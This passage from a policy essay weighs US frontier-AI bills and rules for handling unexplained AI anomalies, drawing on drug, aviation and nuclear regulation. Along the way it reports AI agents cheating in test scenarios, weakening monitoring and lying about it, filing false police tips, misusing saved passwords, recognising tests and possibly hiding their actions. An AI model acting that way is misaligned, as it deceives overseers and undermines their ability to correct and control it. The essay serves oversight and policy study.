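These figures are shares of test runs, so they can't be read as rates for ordinary use, where agents may have fewer chances or less reason to cheat. Comparing the models is more useful, because they all faced the same scenarios. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so a developer's good result with one model is weak evidence about another.

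The number of scenarios also matters. If Gray Swan ran all 25 equally often and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only one, its 0.8% average would mean it cheated in 20% of that scenario's runs. The average would be of little use to a customer whose work resembled that scenario. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would make the average more precise but wouldn't show how the model behaves in other scenarios.

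None of the developers seems to have withdrawn or restricted a model because of these results, but the tracker is only days old, and no law required them to do so. A regulator would also have trouble deciding which of the five rates was too high, since nobody has set a limit.

### The proposals before Congress

Congress is considering several ways to give the government a say over AI, though progress has been slow. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were also negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

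Five other proposals, including two versions of one bill, differ most in who has to prove what:

| Proposal | Who tests | What blocks a release | Burden of proof | Must the developer report an unexplained anomaly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary must justify an order, but it takes effect first | Only if it is a "critical safety incident" |
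| Anthropic's draft, October | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A court order, for imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department must persuade a court before any halt | It covers containment failures; any wider duty is unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November | Private verifiers | A government finding of danger, without binding safety standards | Probably the government, as in July | Unclear |
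| MONITOR Act, December | Private verifiers | Lack of federal approval | Developer must obtain approval | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Developer must meet the standards; the Secretary judges the danger | It must report incidents; whether harmless anomalies count is unclear |

### How the original FRONTIER Act would work

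The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

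Each of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. If the precautions fell short, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the problem. It would then have to send the government the verifier's opinion of that response. The verifier could not stop the model, and nothing in the bill clearly penalises a developer for continuing after an unfavourable opinion, although later regulations could require it to fix the problem.

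The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which might tempt the verifier to be lenient. As a partial safeguard, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, so losing its licence would be its main worry.

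To halt or restrict a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from the developer's control. The order would take effect when the developer received it. The developer could then ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

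This resembles an immediately effective NRC order, but an imminent catastrophe is much harder to show than a potential hazard. The FRONTIER standard also leaves out harm that builds up one person at a time. The clots that led to the Johnson & Johnson pause, for example, could not have met a test of 50 victims in one incident. The bill preserves generally applicable laws and laws protecting children, which would still cover some harm of that kind.

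The bill also sets the same standard for restricting a model as for halting it. In the older fields, regulators can usually take interim measures on weaker evidence than they need for a halt. Under the July text, the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent before ordering a developer to switch off even one dangerous feature. An unexplained anomaly would rarely support that finding unless its possible consequences were already obvious.

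Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. These limits would prevent the government from keeping a model off the market because of an old suspicion, but they would be awkward in a long investigation. The Belgian reactors stayed shut for 20 months over steel whose brittleness nobody ever explained. A halt that long would need about six renewals, and each time the Secretary would have to find that the danger was still imminent.

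### Would the 2026 incidents have been reportable?

Under the July text, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of the model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

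OpenAI's two monitoring cases come close to the last category. Agents weakened the monitoring, and one lied about it. But the lie came after the monitoring was already weaker, so if the agents had honestly misread their instructions, OpenAI could argue that neither case showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The duty to report would therefore depend on why the agents acted as they did, which OpenAI didn't know. A developer that favoured the benign explanation could choose not to report, much as Merck kept Vioxx on sale by attributing its bad trial result to the other drug. California's law has nearly the same wording on deception but is narrower on loss of control, which counts only if it causes death or injury.

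"Loss of control" might cover both OpenAI's cases and Claude's actions on websites, but the FRONTIER text does not define the term. A false tip to the police is a clear sign that an agent did something its developer did not want, but whether the developer had lost control of the model is a matter of interpretation. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

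The 72-hour limit starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that took two months to notice a false police tip would still be on time if it reported the tip within three days of noticing it.

The duty that best fits an unexplained anomaly requires the verifier to tell the government and the developer within seven days if new information or an unexpected ability shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The verifier doesn't have to show harm or identify the cause. The EU code has a similar rule for safety arguments undermined by new evidence, and the FDA can withdraw a drug on similar grounds if it is no longer shown to be safe. The duty works only if the verifier hears about the anomaly. The bill gives verifiers access to unredacted records on request, but they must first know that a record exists.

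### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Three days later, Hashim (2026) criticised it in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He objects that outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

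The Commerce Department would also have to present its own detailed case to a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

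In drug, aviation and nuclear law, the government can act first in an emergency and defend its decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, it would have to defend the decision before a judge first. A judge can move quickly in an urgent case, but government lawyers can't present a detailed argument about an anomaly that nobody understands. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem the night before Challenger's launch, when they advised against launching but couldn't prove that the O-rings would fail.

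A reasonable argument for involving a court is that an official who can halt a model at will could use that power to punish a company or favour its competitors. Hashim himself writes that a capricious executive branch had targeted Anthropic. A court hearing soon after an emergency halt would provide much of the same protection as a hearing beforehand, at less risk to the public. The July version of FRONTIER works roughly this way.

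Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research that FRONTIER lacked. He also reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft's language on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Calvin believes that language would make a court order to halt a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

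### The stronger bills of late 2026

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, but Hashim and colleagues report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.

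Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Under it, a developer would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as the maker of a new drug does, so an anomaly it couldn't explain would count against approval. Licensing helps less with an anomaly that appears after release, when much depends on how easily the regulator can suspend the approval.

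The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the five and the only one with sponsors from both parties, now that Obernolte no longer formally backs FRONTIER. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any use, even internal. This early testing would matter for cases like Anthropic's, which arose in tests and internal work. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

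The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. This could slow the arrival of models whose behaviour nobody has had time to study. Government evaluators would have less reason to please a developer than hired verifiers would. But a government that both tests models and decides whether to block them might be slow to admit that its tests had missed something, as the NRC was after Davis-Besse.

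The outline would require developers to report incidents, impose civil penalties for violations, and let states adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the wording in November, so they could yet require developers to report an unexplained anomaly even if it did no harm.

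Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would not have to comply with most of it until mid-2028.

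## Decision rules for frontier AI approvals

The bills before Congress differ over who should test a frontier model and who could block it. None includes a method for weighing a few unexplained anomalies against millions of uneventful tasks. A regulator could adapt six rules from drugs, aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight. The deadlines in these rules are illustrative, and "regulator" means whichever body the law appoints.

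| Rule | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Deadline | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count and report | Any anomaly, harmful or not | Report it with the number of tasks and a running total that carries over to new versions | Developer reports; regulator can audit the logs | Monthly, or 72 hours once the total passes the developer's prediction | The NRC's running total of errors in cooling models |
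| Two scores | Each reported anomaly | Score the worst plausible effect and the understanding of the cause separately; if the effect is severe and the cause unknown, someone must sign for the risk or use stops | A named executive signs; an outside reviewer checks the scores | 14 days | Goddard's red flags |
| Harm line | Expected severe events exceed a limit published before release | Restrict use until the estimate is below the limit; halt if the fix is late | Regulator sets the limit and checks the developer's estimate | 30 days for the fix | The FAA's risk guidelines |
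| Warning list | One confirmed case of a listed behaviour | Halt the affected ability without waiting for proof of cause | Regulator, with a hearing afterwards | 24 hours to halt, 14 days to hold the hearing | Hy's law |
| Fresh count | A fix or a new version | Give the old record no credit, except where the change cannot affect the result | Outside evaluator | Before release widens | Stopping rules for reactor software |
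| Restart | Developer asks to end a halt | Allow use if the cause is gone, the harm is contained or monitoring can stop it in time | Regulator, in writing, with any dissent attached | 30 days to answer | The return of the Boeing 787 and natalizumab |

The rules deliberately count an old version's anomalies, but not its clean tasks, in the new version's record, so a developer can't erase a bad history by releasing an update.

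The warning list would be the hardest part to write because it would depend on judgment. Doctors could observe how often jaundice from a drug led to death, but nobody has a similar ratio for AI agents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a short list: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. Any of these would trigger an international alert before anyone had confirmed harm, as a single case of smallpox does under the World Health Organization's rules. One reason is that the developer may see its model explain how to make a weapon but can't see what the user does next.

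Gomez and colleagues applied their full set of criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three needed no response. One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Under the criteria, users check whether AI played a part before they consult the warning list. A regulator that wanted to act without waiting for proof of cause would have to consult the list first.

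### Three episodes in 10 million tasks

Suppose a developer tests an agent that does office work. In 10 million tasks, the agent uses a saved password without permission three times. It does no harm and doesn't hide what it did, but the developer can't explain why the agent used the password. Before the trial, the developer had predicted at most one such episode in 100 million tasks. The developer now wants to release the agent for a billion tasks a month. The regulator's limit is 0.1 expected severe events a month, defined as events that cause a death, a serious injury or a loss of more than $1 million.

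At the trial's rate, there would be about 300 episodes a month. Three events are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60 to 880. The share of episodes that would do severe harm is much less certain. If it is 1 in 10,000, the agent would cause one severe event about every three years, but if it is 1 in 100, the agent would cause three a month.

The trial's three harmless episodes rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of this share above 63%. The agent would meet the regulator's limit if fewer than 1 episode in 3,000 did severe harm, but showing this from experience would take about 9,000 harmless episodes, or two and a half years of full release.

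| Rule | Result in this case | Must the regulator know the share that does severe harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Count and report | Report within 72 hours, because there were 30 times as many episodes as predicted | No |
| Two scores | Severe plausible effect and unknown cause, so an executive must sign or use stops | No |
| Harm line | Between 0.03 and 3 severe events a month, against a limit of 0.1 | Yes, unless it has agreed a default |
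| Warning list | No halt, unless unauthorised use of passwords is on the list | No |
| Fresh count | About 10 million clean tasks after a fix to show that episodes are rarer than in the trial | No |
| Restart | About 90 blocked attempts to show that a barrier works well enough | No, but it needs a ceiling |

Without a default, the developer could choose 1 in 10,000 and pass, while a critic could choose 1 in 100 and demand a halt. The regulator could average the two figures, weighted by how likely experts think each is. Because the higher figure implies 100 times as much harm, the average stays above the limit unless experts are nearly 98% sure of the lower one. The regulator could also assume 1 in 100 until the developer shows otherwise. That would allow about 33 million tasks a month, or about 13 million if the regulator also used the upper 95% bound on the number of episodes. The developer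 could then release the agent to a few customers while investigating.

If the regulator had halted the agent, the developer could ask to restart it without finding the cause. The developer might put every password behind a separate server that the agent can't control, then make the agent try to get past the server. If the server blocked all 90 of 90 independent attempts, its failure rate would probably be below 1 in 30. At 1 in 30, three severe events a month would fall to 0.1. The regulator wouldn't need to know the cause or the exact share of harmful episodes, as long as that share was no higher than 1 in 100.

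Monitoring would have to work extremely well to achieve the same reduction. It must detect the episode, someone must respond in time, and the response must contain the harm. If each step works 90% of the time, 27% of the harm remains, or about 0.8 severe events a month. To meet the limit, each step would have to work nearly 99% of the time.

Developers have published few limits that a regulator could use for this calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most said only that they "may consider" major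 steps such as a pause.

### How AI differs from drugs, aircraft and reactors

Some features of AI help a regulator. An agent that performs a billion tasks a month builds a record much faster than an aircraft can, and its developer can cheaply repeat a test thousands of times. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can stop every copy within minutes. But several other differences make the six rules harder to apply.

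Developers change their models often, and an update can behave badly even if its tests look good. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update's tests had mostly looked good, but it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The fresh-count rule would have given the update no credit for the old version's record. But developers may replace a model before it has built up a record of its own. In the password case, showing that episodes had become ten times rarer than in the trial would take about 100 million clean tasks, or three months at 33 million a month.

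Running the old and new versions side by side on similar tasks can give an earlier answer. With 17 million tasks each, the old version should have about five episodes. If five episodes occurred, all in the old version, the chance of that split between two equally reliable versions would be only 1 in 32. The regulator should also compare each version with a fixed early one, because small declines can add up unnoticed, just as repeated small increases in a reactor's limits can. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry's standards slip similarly.

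Models can also often recognise a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had several models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, passing tests after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests can also mislead because testers may give a model less computing time or worse tools than its users will. The best remedy is to count real tasks in a small, closely monitored release, although that exposes some customers to the fault.

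Copies of a model share the same weights, so they share its faults. An aviation regulator must judge whether a crack found in one aircraft is likely in others, but an AI regulator can normally assume that every copy has the fault. Models from different developers may also share a fault if they learned from the same material. Gomez and colleagues cite an audit in which ten major chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites 33% of the time.

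Shared faults make averages less reassuring. The password episodes may average ten a day, but hundreds could happen in one afternoon if a popular website changed its login page, overwhelming the people monitoring the agent. A staged release limits the size of such a burst. Safeguards can also fail together. Two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time will both fail 2% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they are not.

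Once attackers know how to trigger an AI anomaly, they can do it deliberately, and the rate from the trial no longer applies. Drug regulators rarely face this problem, because publicity about a side effect doesn't make the drug more dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a database that attributed 211 of its 370 AI incidents in 2025 to malicious actors. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes in wording or format switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries.

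Developers should report anomalies confidentially at first. If an attacker could trigger the anomaly at will, the regulator should estimate harm from the likely number of attacks, not from how often it happened by accident. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could stage incidents. The regulator should therefore confirm that an anomaly is real before ordering a warning-list halt, but it need not know the cause.

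No regulator can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and anyone who downloaded them can still run it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the developer of such a model can't observe incidents either, so reporting rules don't cover it. If people ran the office agent at a billion tasks a month for five years, it would be expected to cause between 1.8 and 180 severe events, and nobody could order a halt. The regulator could first require a period of hosted use and apply the harm line to the model's whole expected life. One argument against this is that publishing the weights lets outside researchers study a fault and perhaps explain it sooner.

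### Choosing a severity scale

The harm line also requires the regulator to define a severe event, and existing scales and thresholds are hard to compare. On the scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the top level for physical harm starts above a million deaths. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 50 victims. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates harm from 0 to 5, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that these ratings only rank incidents. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, so an average of the ratings has no clear meaning.

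A scale can also be too coarse to be useful. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of self-driving car incidents as negligible or minor, so weighting incidents by severity added little information. Gomez and colleagues had trouble scoring harm spread over many people. At one point, users of xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. The incident scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but didn't reach 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine the scores.

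A regulator can act before it has worked out how every kind of harm compares with the others. It could start with deaths, serious injuries and large financial losses, and for other harms watch for a rise above the usual rate. Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for such rises when a harm never stops completely. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users (some 500,000 people) showed signs of a possible mental health emergency. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause these emergencies. But if the share rose to 0.10% after an update, about 200,000 more people would show these signs, and the regulator could ask why without deciding how their distress compares with the harm from a cyberattack.

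### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl would make a numerical limit part of the approval. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and the developer would have to show that the system meets the limit.

Their test, RoMA, starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many small random changes to it. For each version, it records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after rescaling, testers can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if such errors are too rare to appear in the sample. A related method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is within the limit. On small neural networks for preventing mid-air collisions,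 RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer in less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

This approach separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical job of measuring it. Outside testers can repeat the measurement after every update because they don't need the model's weights.

Very low limits, however, require an impractical number of test inputs. In their main example, Levy and Perl set a limit of one failure per billion hours for a car's emergency braking system. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 100 times as many inputs for a margin one-tenth as large. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, testers would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take 73,000 years at a million a second. If they instead counted independent runs without a failure, they would need about 4.6 billion runs. Levy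 and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious and could make developers abandon models that are safe enough.

The method also fits language models poorly, because its formal guarantee requires confidence scores to follow a bell curve and theirs often don't. In one check the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but an error of 1 in 500 is thousands of times larger than the rate of password episodes.

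Even a valid certificate covers only the inputs the authority chose. Levy and Perl exclude attackers and unfamiliar situations, so an agent could misuse a password in a situation nobody had thought to include and still not breach its certificate. The certificate could therefore supplement, but not replace, a count of anomalies in real use.

### Evidence that expires

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to decide what an AI system may do when some evidence is missing. The assessment covers the whole system, including the model's tools, permissions and safeguards. Evaluators classify each relevant safety claim as supported, refuted or unresolved, and the system can't go into full use while a claim about a high-consequence harm remains unresolved. An unexplained anomaly that undermined such a claim would therefore count against the developer. Evaluators can decide to deploy the system,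 restrict it, fix it, stop it or refer the matter to a higher authority.

Srivastava's invented example is a customer service agent that can issue refunds. In three of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a document made the agent attempt a refund above its limit. Testers then forced 25 such attempts, and none went through. But with so few attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%. This was above the 10% maximum the testers had set in advance, so the claim that excessive refunds would be blocked stayed unresolved. After the developers added a separate check on a server, none of 60 more forced attempts went through, which lowered the upper bound to 6%. Srivastava would still allow only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because there was no evidence from real use.

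Srivastava also gives every piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on. A major change to the model cancels evidence that depends critically on the model, while a test of an unrelated part remains valid. This wastes less evidence than restarting the whole count after every update. But developers have to declare these dependencies, and nobody can reliably predict which of a neural network's behaviours an update will change. He also acknowledges that his scheme doesn't add up small changes, which a regulator could fix with a running total like the NRC's.

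Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test and warns that a system could satisfy all his rules and still be unsafe.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a simpler approval process. A system would need a separate minimum score for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing, so a good record couldn't make up for weak control. The certificate would expire, and the authority could revoke it after a serious incident. But there is no agreed way to score alignment from 0 to 100. The formula also has a mistake or a missing explanation, because risk means expected harm, yet a system passes by scoring *above* the threshold.

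### What an anomaly does to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and other hazardous industries have long asked for them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that AI regulators might eventually require one before a company trains a frontier model, and decide separately whether to let the company release it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since begun using safety cases for some risks.

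Developers can argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The password episodes would seriously weaken a claim that the agent never exceeds its permissions. They would matter less to a claim that safeguards can contain the agent, provided the developer had assumed it might misuse a password. A regulator could therefore ask the developer to list, before release, the observations that would defeat its argument. If one of them happened, the developer couldn't easily dismiss it as irrelevant.

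Critics doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers designed safety cases for mature systems, and that they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A persuasive safety case might then create false confidence. This objection applies to any approval that depends on a safety model, so it supports limiting the first release more than it supports dropping the written argument. Without that argument, a regulator would struggle to tell which of the developer's assumptions an anomaly had contradicted.

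### Delay, incumbents and under-reporting

The most obvious objection to these rules is that they would delay the benefits of AI. Limiting the office agent to 33 million tasks a month instead of a billion would prevent an expected 0.03 to 2.9 severe events a month, and customers would lose roughly 330 million to 33 billion tasks for each event prevented. If the loss is near the higher figure, the restriction is probably not worthwhile.

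However, customers who still have the previous version lose only the improvement. If the previous version is more dangerous, restricting the new one would increase the risk, so the regulator should relax the limit.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation would avoid long delays by setting a deadline for government tests. The government couldn't block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this check would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. She contrasts the blueprint with a framework Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

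The rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. A newcomer whose agent performs 10 million tasks a month would need ten months to collect 100 million clean ones, while a company running a billion a month would need three days. The harm line favours the newcomer, because even if 1 episode in 100 did severe harm, the newcomer's agent would cause only 0.03 expected severe events a month and could keep operating while it built up a record. But 30 newcomers with the same fault would together cause an expected 0.9 a month, so the regulator would also need to limit the risk per task, as the FAA limits the risk to each person on board.

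Khan also says the cost of audits could burden start-ups. She suggests that government staff could do the assessments, since only about five companies currently develop frontier models. Start-ups would then not have to pay for an auditor, provided the government didn't charge for the work.

Under-reporting may be the hardest problem, because every rule depends on someone noticing and reporting anomalies. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most early warnings but have the least reason to report them. A company that searches its logs carefully will also look worse than one that doesn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied nine safety-critical American industries and found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn from incidents and punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages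 voluntary reports. A regulator could promise not to penalise developers for anomalies they report promptly, and fine them only for anomalies they conceal.

Independent sources make concealment harder and let the regulator estimate how many incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Suppose an AI developer reports 60 episodes and outside auditors, searching separately, find 30, including 20 that the developer also reported. The developer reported two-thirds of the episodes the auditors found, which suggests that its 60 reports cover about two-thirds of all episodes, for a total of about 90. This estimate would be too low if both searches missed the same kind of episode, which is likely if an agent has learned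 to hide what it does.
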